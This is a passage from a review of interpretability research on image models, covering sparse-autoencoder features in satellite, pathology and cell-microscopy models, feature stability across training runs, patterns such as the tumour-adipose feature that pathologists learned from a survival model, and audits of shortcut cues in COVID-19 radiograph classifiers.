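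Climate changes gradually across the globe, so almost any compact region will have a fairly uniform climate. That could explain this apparent discovery of forest types without labels. When the researchers used features to divide all the forest squares into subtypes, the result agreed with maps of biomes and natural vegetation about as well as random compact divisions did. The random dictionary also had features that were at least as concentrated in single climates, but they covered less of each zone. Its dry savanna feature was active in the Sahel but not in southern Africa, South America or Australia.

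The strongest features also mostly encode location. Six of them account for 40% of the total squared activation, and they largely follow the directions in which AlphaEarth's vectors vary most. That variation is mainly between regions, so a concept found on several continents may be split among several regional features. Field data would be needed to tell whether the three woody-vegetation features distinguish kinds of vegetation or just parts of the world.

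The second use is to warn people when a map model is working outside the conditions it learned from. The area-of-applicability method, developed by Meyer and Pebesma, treats a new pixel with suspicion if it lies far from all the training pixels. Benson and colleagues measured this distance as

d(x) = average over the five nearest training pixels of √(Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

where x is the new pixel, x′ a training pixel, and wⱼ reflects how much the map model relies on feature j. They computed d once with the original dimensions and once with the SAE features, and checked which version better ranked the map model's errors on places left out of training. They repeated this for 88 choices of left-out places.

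For vegetation height, the SAE version ranked the errors better in 77 of the 88 cases on AlphaEarth and 75 on Tessera. The median rank correlation rose by 0.17 on AlphaEarth and 0.21 on Tessera. For elevation, it did better in only 41 and 49 cases, about as expected by chance. On AlphaEarth, an untrained sparse code made from random directions improved the vegetation-height results as much as the SAE did, so the gain there doesn't depend on learned features. On Tessera, the random code's improvement was about a third of the SAE's.

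A better ranking also doesn't guarantee safer warnings. With Europe left out, the SAE version flagged 526 of 6,910 pixels that the original version accepted, but it accepted 271 that the original version flagged. Neither version can detect a change in what the same signal indicates. For instance, if forests in a new country are taller but look the same to the satellite, their pixels will seem familiar and the predicted heights will be wrong. Benson and colleagues conclude that neither use is reliable enough for practice yet.

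### Gene activity as a reference for tissue

Laboratories can measure gene activity on the same slice of tissue that the microscope photographs, whereas a land cover map may be several years older than the satellite image. The technique, spatial transcriptomics, records where RNA copies of each gene lie. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used such measurements from 27 tissue sections to map 52 kinds of cell by their marker genes. It locates plasma cells, for example, where the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 are all unusually active. Neither the image model nor the SAE receives any gene data, so a match between a feature and a cell map must come from the appearance of the tissue.

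The researchers trained an SAE on each of 11 image models and merged its features into 3,000 groups, so that models with larger dictionaries would not have more chances to match. For each kind of cell, they selected the group with the highest

Q = ρ − 3U

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activity and the gene map, and U is a penalty for following other kinds of cell as well. Suppose a group correlates with plasma cells at 0.6, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5. A group that followed only plasma cells would correlate with B cells at about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, simply because the two occur together. If the actual figure is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. U is the root mean square of these excesses over the other kinds of cell, so if every excess were 0.1, Q would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

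Average scores ranged from 0.299 to 0.371 for the eight pathology models and from 0.214 to 0.232 for the three models trained on ordinary images. The gap was especially large for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, with average correlations of 0.57 for the pathology models and 0.09 for the others. None of the models had a group that followed mast cells or certain other immune cells.

A missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Vilars and colleagues trained a simple predictor directly on the models' vectors, and it located T cells clearly better with the pathology models than with the others. Yet the feature groups of both kinds of model tracked T cells about equally well. The vectors contained the information, but the SAE had not gathered it into one group.

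The benchmark ranks image models that all went through the same SAE procedure, so the ranking doesn't show how well a random dictionary would match the genes. It also starts from known cell types, and it excludes fibroblasts and liver cells because the measurements lacked their main markers. To test an unnamed feature, a researcher could instead start from the feature and look for genes that are more active where it appears. This might link the feature to a biological process even if it matches no known cell type. The result would need to be repeated on new tissue, because some of several thousand genes will match by chance.

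### Changing the cells and watching the feature

Cell microscopy allows a more direct test, because researchers can alter the cells. They know which gene they switched off in each well of a plate, even if nobody can describe how the cells look different. Donhauser and colleagues used this knowledge to study two large models trained to fill in hidden parts of six-channel cell images.

The largest differences between cell images are often the least interesting, such as those caused by the normal cycle of cell division. To reduce their influence, the researchers whitened the model's vectors, which means rescaling them so that untreated cells varied equally in every direction. For example, if untreated cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and switching off a gene shifts cells by 1 along the second, the ordinary variation along the first hides this shift.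 After whitening, both directions have a standard deviation of 1, and the shift is 2.

They then extracted 8,192 features with a method that replaces the SAE's encoder with a repeated search:

1. Find the five dictionary directions that best align with the image's vector.
2. Calculate the strengths with which these five best rebuild the vector, and subtract the result.
3. Repeat both steps on what remains, for 20 rounds in all, so that at most 100 features are active.
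4. Adjust the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, and move on to the next images.

Subtracting the dominant patterns first lets later rounds pick up weaker ones. It also kept most of the dictionary in use. Only 341 features were almost never active, compared with 8,026 in a standard TopK SAE on the same whitened data.

Donhauser and colleagues looked for features that respond to a particular treatment. For each feature, they took the share of images with that treatment on which the feature was active and subtracted the share for all other treatments. More than 100 features had a difference of at least 10 percentage points for some group of related genes. For individual genes, the best features were almost as selective as the best of 964 measurements that experts had designed for cell images. The two sets also tended to do well on the same genes (a correlation of 0.71). The researchers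 think this suggests that both capture similar patterns, but it could also mean that some genes change cells so much that almost any measurement detects the change.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's vectors, also measured how much biological information the features keep. Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time for cell type and 2.6% for the gene groups.

| What the probe had to identify | Number of classes | Accuracy on the original vectors |
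|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% |
| Gene switched off, strong effects only | 5 | 94.6% |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% |
| Gene silenced with short RNA | 1,138 | 51.6% |
| Group of related genes switched off | 39 | 32.1% |

When Donhauser and colleagues repeated this on vectors rebuilt from the features, accuracy hardly changed for cell type, batch and the five strong effects, but it fell for the other two tasks. Those tasks involve the subtlest changes, so the features lose the most information where unnoticed patterns seem most likely. The model's vectors also contain information about which experiment, or batch, an image came from, so a feature that seems to respond to a gene might really be responding to that day's staining. To guard against this, the researchers trained and tested every probe except the batch one on separate experiments.

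Finally, experts examined some of the features. One feature tracked the loss of genes that help cells stick together, and the images that matched it best showed small, bright, isolated cells. In five images, an expert marked 31 of 124 cells as looking untreated, presumably because the gene editing had failed in them. The feature's heat map was dark over 27 of these 31 cells and brightest in rings around the affected cells, which may mean that the feature responds to missing parts of the cell's internal skeleton. This is good evidence for one feature, which the researchers chose because its biology was clear. It doesn't show how many of the other features experts could explain, or whether any would lead to a new biomarker.

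### Different training runs find different features

All of these tests start with a feature that another training run might not produce. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models and changed only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that made the directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means the same direction).

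On Pythia 160M, a small model, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, which is about 50 times larger, SAEs with four times as many features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features had labels that predicted their activity well, so a faithful label doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another SAE.

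More training data helps, but a researcher who watches only the reconstruction error may stop adding it too early. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million vectors from a language model. The SAE trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million but shared only 2% of its features. With 50 million vectors, the figure rose to 29%.

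A feature that fails to reappear may not be noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the figures above, partly because the models and SAEs differ and partly because the test compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

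Removing the unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. But as a set, the unstable features spanned nearly the same space in every run. It is as if one run had produced features for "large" and "dark" cell nuclei, while the next had produced features for "large and dark" and "large and pale" ones. Both pairs would cover the same variation, but the names for one pair would not fit the other.

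An auditor who keeps only stable features could discard the ones most worth finding. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data also suggest that SAEs mostly miss rare directions. A rare disease or an unusual cell might therefore appear only in unstable features, if at all.

### Does the matching feature have the same effect?

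These seed experiments used language models and mainly compared directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and compared what features do. Ablation needs no name, so the test that Zafeiriou and colleagues applied to named Gleason features works just as well on unnamed ones. Li removed a feature, recorded the change δ in the model's output, then removed its partner from another SAE and recorded the change δ′. The error is

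ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 photographs that the SAEs had not been trained on. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes, since 0.5² = 0.25. One with the right size but a direction 30 degrees off just fails, at 0.27.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
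|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li took the partner from an SAE with random directions, no pair passed. This test distinguishes trained from random dictionaries, which the count of matching map groups could not do. But many pairs with similar directions also failed. In DINOv2's layer 6, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and 208 of them failed. Two features can have similar directions but be active on different parts of the image, so removing them has different effects.

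Running the rest of the model for every feature takes a lot of compute, so Li also tried comparing only what the two features add at the SAE's layer. This shortcut gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test photographs. One pair that passed it kept failing the full test on new photographs, so the full test is still worth running for important features.

Each SAE learned from only 4,000 photographs, or about a million patch vectors. Results from language models suggest that more data would make features more repeatable, which could raise the pass rates. The photographs showed everyday scenes, so features of tissue or satellite images may pass at different rates. Because the test needs no labels, researchers could run it on those images without help from experts.

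### Keeping a catalogue of features

Suppose a hospital names all 2,048 features of its prostate grader and then retrains the autoencoder. If the features behaved like those in Li's three settings, between about 240 and 1,430 of the names would carry over to a feature with nearly the same effect. Experts would have to name the rest again. The names are therefore only useful with the exact autoencoder they describe, and the hospital should store the two together.

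The catalogue would also be incomplete. If it has no feature for pen marks, another training run might still find one, so its absence is weak evidence that the grader does not use pen marks. Training several autoencoders and recording how often each feature recurs would show which features the hospital can expect to find again and which ones a single run would have missed.

Results that combine many features can be more stable than the features themselves. Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs for each image model, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.014, much less than the gap between pathology and general models. Most of the Gleason maps were also about equally accurate after retraining. A hospital could therefore reasonably trust a map built from 16 features for well-formed glands, even if the next SAE splits the same evidence among different features.

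## Can people learn a pattern that a model found first?

A feature may mean nothing to people looking at the images, even if it reappears in every training run and removing it changes the model's output. People have had several chances to learn such patterns from models, and in some cases the models made predictions that experts could not make from the same images.

### Sex from the retina, race from radiographs

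Ophthalmologists do not normally try to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network that could do it with an AUC of 0.97. Its heat maps highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels, which suggests that the network used the eye's anatomy, but the maps do not show what differs between men and women. A later study using StylEx found one difference, in the vessels behind the retina, that its expert panel could not explain.

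Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) got further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They studied visualisations from a similar network, wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and measured each one. Nine held up on one set of images, and five of those held up on another. In male eyes, for example, the vessels branched more and the area around the optic disc was darker. Ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance improved significantly after learning these differences.

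How models predict race has been harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They tested simple explanations by using factors such as body mass index and diagnosis to predict race on their own. Body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The models' predictions also stayed accurate after the researchers filtered out the fine detail or the coarse structure of the images.

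Such tests can rule out only the explanations somebody thinks of. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process the images affects these predictions, so part of the signal may not come from patients' bodies. Neither study gives radiologists a description they could apply themselves.

### How a survival model led to a pattern in bowel cancer

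The best-documented case of people learning from a model comes from bowel cancer. Patients with tumours at the same stage can have very different outcomes, and doctors want to know who needs chemotherapy. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, with stage II or III cancer. Pathologists had outlined tumours on some slides so that software could find the tumour on the others, but nobody labelled which patterns were dangerous. The network's only training labels were each patient's survival time and cause of death.

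The network takes patches of tumour about half a millimetre wide and gives each patient i a risk score fᵢ. Training maximises the product, over all patients who died of the cancer, of

exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

where the sum covers everyone still being followed when patient i died, including patient i. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first one dies next, the fraction is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. If one of the others dies next, it is only 0.21. Training therefore raises the scores of patients who die early.

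The AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 on other patients from the same period and 0.69 on more recent ones. To find out what the score depended on, Wulczyn and colleagues first tried nine variables that doctors already record, such as age, grade and how far the tumour had spread. Together these explained only 18% of the variation in the score.

They then used a separate network, which measures how alike two images are, to sort the patches into 200 clusters. For each patient, they calculated how much of the tumour fell into each cluster. All 200 clusters together explained 73% of the variation in the score for the first group of patients and 80% for the second. Ten of the clusters explained 57% and 61%. Three pathologists described example patches from these ten.

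One cluster showed small groups of poorly organised tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called it the tumour-adipose feature (TAF). The survival model gave these patches an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches in which the tumour had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a recognised warning sign, averaged only 1.03. The amount of TAF alone predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the full model's.

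Another of the ten clusters contained out-of-focus tissue, mostly from less aggressive tumours. Patients with more of this tissue tended to have lower risk scores in the first group, but the association was not significant in the second. The model may have picked up a quirk of the older slides. The same search can therefore find both a promising medical pattern and a possible shortcut, and somebody has to look at the patches to tell them apart.

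The clusters came from a different network, so TAF describes tissue that the survival model gives high scores, not a feature taken from inside that model. Wulczyn and colleagues did not edit or remove the fat to see whether the score fell, so the model may respond to the tumour cells next to the fat, or to something else that tends to occur there.

### Is it only a sign of how deep the tumour has grown?

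A tumour often reaches fat after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall. Pathologists already record how deep a tumour has grown as its T category, with T3 and T4 for the deepest, so TAF could be a stand-in for that depth.

A pattern can seem to predict death only because it is more common in advanced tumours. Suppose there are 100 patients with T3 tumours, of whom 20% die, and 100 with more advanced T4 tumours, of whom 50% die. A pattern that has no effect of its own appears in 20 of the T3 tumours and 60 of the T4 tumours. Of the 80 patients with the pattern, 34 die (43%), compared with 36 of the 120 without it (30%). But within the T3 group, and within the T4 group, the death rate is the same with or without the pattern.

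Wulczyn and colleagues made this comparison within T3, and the amount of TAF was still significantly associated with survival. This is good evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation. Other explanations are still possible, including obesity and the irregular tumour edge that pathologists call an infiltrative border. The team also lacked data on tumour budding, in which single cells or tiny groups break away from the edge of the tumour.

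They then tested whether people could recognise the pattern. Two pathologists and three people from outside that specialty judged which of 200 patches, half of them TAF, showed it. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others 90.0% to 95.5%. People did not need expertise in pathology once they had been shown what to look for. The two pathologists gave the same answer for 93.5% of the patches, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87 if each said yes to half of them.

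### Teaching the pattern to pathologists

Recognising TAF in a prepared patch is easier than finding it on a whole slide and judging how much there is. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the harder task in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), with two experienced pathologists and 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. The pathologists studied example patches from the original work and practised together on other cases. They then examined all the tumour slides under an ordinary microscope, separately and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored TAF in each case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread.

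They chose the same one of the four scores in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether TAF was widespread (kappa 0.69). L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with published kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of blood or lymph vessels on the standard stain, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding. Two people who had just learned a new term therefore agreed on it about as well as pathologists agree on terms they have used for years, though these two had practised together, which probably helped.

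After the pathologists settled their disagreements, the researchers compared the final scores with survival. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare death rates between groups. A ratio of 1.55 means patients in the first group died at a rate 55% higher than those in the second. All the figures are adjusted for tumour stage, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from colon cancer |
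|---|---|---|
| Multifocal or widespread, against less or none | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Unifocal, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The first row was the main planned comparison. It was significant for death from any cause but not for death from colon cancer, which the original model had learned to predict. Only 36 of the 123 deaths were counted as colon cancer deaths, so the study had little power to detect a difference in them, and incomplete records may have hidden some colon cancer deaths.

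The other rows show that the association came from widespread TAF. Smaller amounts made no visible difference, though the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Widespread TAF remained associated with both outcomes after the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, grade, tumour location and invasion of blood or lymph vessels. The useful concept for a pathologist is therefore "widespread TAF", since the mere presence of TAF means little.

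### Pathologists had noticed something similar

*Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, which appeared a few months after Wulczyn and colleagues' paper, describes a pattern that pathologists had noticed in routine work. A tumour counts as SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

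*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) checked how far the two patterns overlap. Of 175 published TAF patches, 117 (67%) also showed SARIFA, including all 25 of the patches most typical of the cluster. None of 125 patches without TAF showed SARIFA. In the TAF patches without SARIFA, a strip of other tissue often separated the tumour from the fat. Some contained only mucus next to the fat, or inflamed tissue or nerve cells that resembled tumour cells.

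Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45 of 138 SARIFA-negative tumours, and these patients' survival did not differ significantly from that of the other 93. Direct contact may therefore account for most of TAF's link with survival, although a moderate effect could go undetected in a group this small. The human definition seems to have made the model's pattern more precise by excluding patches that merely look similar.

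This overlap makes TAF a weaker example of a discovery gap. The model's pattern was new to the medical literature, but some pathologists could already see something close to it without help. However, two groups with different starting points arrived at nearly the same pattern, so it is much less likely to be an accident of one network or one hospital.

The later evidence is strongest for the human version. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome*, pooled published studies that adjusted for other risk factors. The hazard ratio was 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer, in 5,932 patients, and 1.53 (1.39–1.68) for death from any cause, in 4,545. Agreement between readers (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. In one of the studies, direct contact predicted worse outcomes in both T3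 and T4 tumours. However, all the studies were retrospective, and several of the meta-analysis authors had worked on them.

Fewer studies have followed up on TAF itself. Among 196 patients in the 2024 comparison, those with TAF had worse outcomes, but the TAF cases included every SARIFA-positive tumour. Other models have produced similar findings. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) describes machine-learned tissue features linked to the spread of bowel cancer. One of these features consists mostly of fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. Only 11 of its 35 published example patches met the SARIFA definition, so it is related to TAF but not the same.

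Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues examined another survival model, trained on different patients, in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026). Among 349 tumours, those that were SARIFA-positive had about eight times the odds of a high-risk score, after adjusting for T category and spread to the lymph nodes. T category made no significant difference. The three variables together separated high-risk from low-risk scores with an AUC of only 0.69, so this model must use much more than contact with fat.

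### Two features that predict a galaxy's chemistry

In astronomy, Wu (2025) built an image network meant to be readable from the start (*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*). The network is ordinary except that, just before the output, it keeps the four strongest of its 512 features and sets the rest to zero. Unlike an SAE, it learns its sparse features while it learns the task.

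One task was to predict metallicity, which here means the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas. Astronomers usually measure it by splitting the galaxy's light into a spectrum. Wu trained the network to estimate it from colour images of about 117,000 galaxies. Two features did nearly all the work:

metallicity ≈ w₆₁A₆₁ + w₂₅₆A₂₅₆ + b

A₆₁ and A₂₅₆ are the strengths of features 61 and 256, and w₆₁, w₂₅₆ and b are constants. The typical error was 0.087 dex, or about 22%, compared with 0.085 dex for an ordinary network. Wu describes feature 61 as red, face-on galaxies with bright cores, which have high metallicity, and feature 256 as edge-on blue discs, which have low metallicity.

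The link to orientation is suspicious, because a galaxy's chemistry does not depend on the angle from which we see it. Wu explains that the telescope's optical fibres collect light from only part of each galaxy. When a disc is edge-on, this light includes more of the outskirts, where metallicity is lower. The same disc seen face-on would appear richer in oxygen because the fibre would miss those regions. The feature therefore reflects a known measurement bias as well as the physics of galaxies. Testing the network's accuracy on new galaxies can't reveal this bias, because their measurements share it.

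The short descriptions may also leave something out. Wu tried to reproduce the two features from those of Zoobot, a network trained to predict how volunteers describe galaxies' shapes, but a linear model recovered only 25% of the variation in feature 61 and 11% in feature 256. Zoobot may ignore colour, which Wu's descriptions mention, or the features may contain more than the descriptions convey. To help decide between these explanations, one group of astronomers could rank new galaxies by feature strength after seeing examples, and another could rank them using only the written description. If the first group did much better, the description would be incomplete.

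Wu retrained the network three times and got similar errors each time, but did not report whether the same two features reappeared. The two features are active on 99.6% and 87.9% of galaxies, so they work more like sliding scales than yes-or-no labels.

### Are sparse autoencoders the right tool for discovery?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They accept the negative results on known concepts. In 113 tests on text, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the language model's own vectors. Written instructions also controlled a language model's output better than strengthening an SAE feature did. They point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, which is a disadvantage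 when the concept is already known.

They argue that discovery is different because the researcher needs a list of candidates to choose from and can catch mistakes later. Once somebody has put a candidate into words, people or software can mark it on new data and test it without using the feature again. So even an unreliable feature is useful if it leads to the right idea.

The work on TAF followed this pattern closely. Software produced 200 candidates, the researchers chose the ones that predicted the model's score, and pathologists described them. Two other pathologists then tested one of the candidates with a microscope and no model. The candidates came from clustering, not an SAE, and Wu's features did not come from an SAE either. These cases support listing candidates and testing them, but they don't show whether SAEs produce better lists than other methods.

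Most of Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from text, where the later check takes little work. A language model can label thousands of headlines for "economic inequality" without further training. For a new tissue pattern, someone first has to train people to see it, and they then have to examine the slides. A failed check is also harder to interpret. If the Monza pathologists had found no link with survival, the pattern might have been useless, or the description might have missed the part that mattered.

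### Do machine concepts need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words to understand AI. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words will often mislead. For example, a unit that tracks the mood of a text probably responds to something other than what people mean by "sentiment", and a new word would remind researchers to look for the differences. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. People must also be able to learn the concept it names.

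Hewitt and colleagues' main example of people learning a model's concepts comes from chess. Earlier researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title. Hewitt and colleagues see this as evidence that people can learn concepts that are alien to them. In their own experiments, they added made-up words to a language model's vocabulary and trained those words to control the length and variety of its answers. This mostly tests whether a machine can learn a human concept.

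Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words because the long descriptions we could make by combining old ones are too clumsy to think with. We could replace "house" with a description every time, but we could not easily build words like "houseboat" from that description.

The bowel cancer work gives some support to each side. Every part of TAF has an ordinary name, and one sentence can describe it. In their meta-analysis, Reitsam and colleagues propose replacing "SARIFA" with "tumour–adipocyte contact" because the new term is more descriptive. But the short label was useful. Pathologists could grade and count the pattern it named, and add "widespread" to the label. It also kept the pattern separate from "invasion into fat", which many readers would have taken to mean T3.

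Researchers can also coin a label too early. "Tumour-adipose feature" initially meant whatever patches an algorithm had grouped together, including some without any tumour cells next to the fat. They could name whatever networks respond to when identifying race in radiographs, but no radiologist could use the name. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

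### When does a coined term count as a concept?

People must be able to apply the term to new images without consulting the model. Accuracy on a balanced set of patches is a reasonable start, but whole cases are a better test because they include doubtful examples and the pattern may be rare. Some of the readers should be people who did not help develop the term. Direct contact with fat has the best record, with good agreement in several groups of patients. TAF has been scored on whole cases mainly by people who worked on it, and Wu's galaxy features have not been tested with readers.

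The term must also predict something on new data, and what it should predict depends on its purpose. A medical researcher wants it to predict the patient's outcome, while someone explaining a model needs it to predict what the model does. A term can do one without the other. For example, the retinal differences help ophthalmologists tell male eyes from female ones, but the network might use something else to tell them apart.

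Comparing the network's mistakes with a trained ophthalmologist's could help to settle this. Suppose the network is right for 97% of eyes and the ophthalmologist for 70%, and each is equally accurate for men and women. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer for 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.03 × 0.30, or about 69%, of eyes. Agreement clearly above 69% would suggest that they use some of the same cues, or at least that the same eyes are difficult for both. A more direct test would be to edit the vessels in the image and measure the network's response.

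Finally, the term should not be a stand-in for a variable that people already know. TAF passed this test for tumour depth. Feature 256 partly fails it because of the galaxies' orientation, and the apparent vegetation types in AlphaEarth may only reflect climate and location. Passing is always provisional, because researchers can only check the variables they have measured. A feature that turns out to track the angle of a galaxy or the settings of an X-ray machine needs no new word, but it can still be useful because people then know what to correct.

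## What hidden dependencies have audits found?

Auditors have found medical image models that depend on lettering in radiographs, ink on skin, or the machine that scanned a slide. Some auditors ranked named concepts, while others compared images from different sources, which requires records of where the images came from but no names for their features.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of an image

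In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that the networks relied heavily on differences between image collections (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

The published networks had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. The team reproduced this setup by combining 408 positive radiographs from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a network can score well without learning anything about the disease. The team also built a second collection, with both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain.

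Networks trained on the first collection did well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection, so using images from a single region had not solved the problem. The gap remained when the team counted only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the gap might have arisen from journal figures showing unusually clear disease, while some Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test.

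To find out what the networks used, the team made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the side markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right, and they also highlighted the edges of the image. The team then trained an image generator to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as real disease does, but also the side markers and image borders. The generator learned from the image collections and not from the classifier, so its edits showed which differences a classifier could use.

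The team therefore edited some radiographs by hand. In one test, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose by 13.85 for the negative image, enough to turn a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 99%. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's log odds as much. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they don't give the average effect.

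DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. The side markers differed between the collections, but patient positioning gave similar clues in both. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex equally well in both, which would help predict COVID-19 if more men than women in the data had it. The team concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared in the new setting, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts.

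DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested four collections of COVID-19 radiographs for particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, curated by medical professionals, showed no such differences. This approach can screen data before anyone trains a model, but only for shortcuts that have a detector.

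### Lettering that makes two radiographs seem alike

A foundation model can pass a shortcut on to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on vectors from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They used the same two sources as the earlier study, the NIH and the GitHub collection of journal and web images, but this time the GitHub images included some negative cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but mislabelled 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19.

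Comparing the two sources exposed the problem but not its cause. To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which traces the similarity between two images' vectors back to pairs of places, one in each image. In the COVID-19 images they show, the similarity came from lettering that appeared in both. BiLRP required no list of concepts or records of where the images came from, but a person still had to recognise the highlighted marks as lettering.

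Ordinary CLIP had a similar weakness. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every photograph in a test of eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

### Ranking 20,000 words by their effect on a diagnosis

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, search for shortcuts by testing thousands of words. They mainly studied OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model that writes text, and asked it to complete a sentence saying whether a skin lesion was benign or malignant. The method has four steps:

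1. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scores how well each image matches each concept on a list. The list contains the 20,000 most common English words and a set of dermatology terms.
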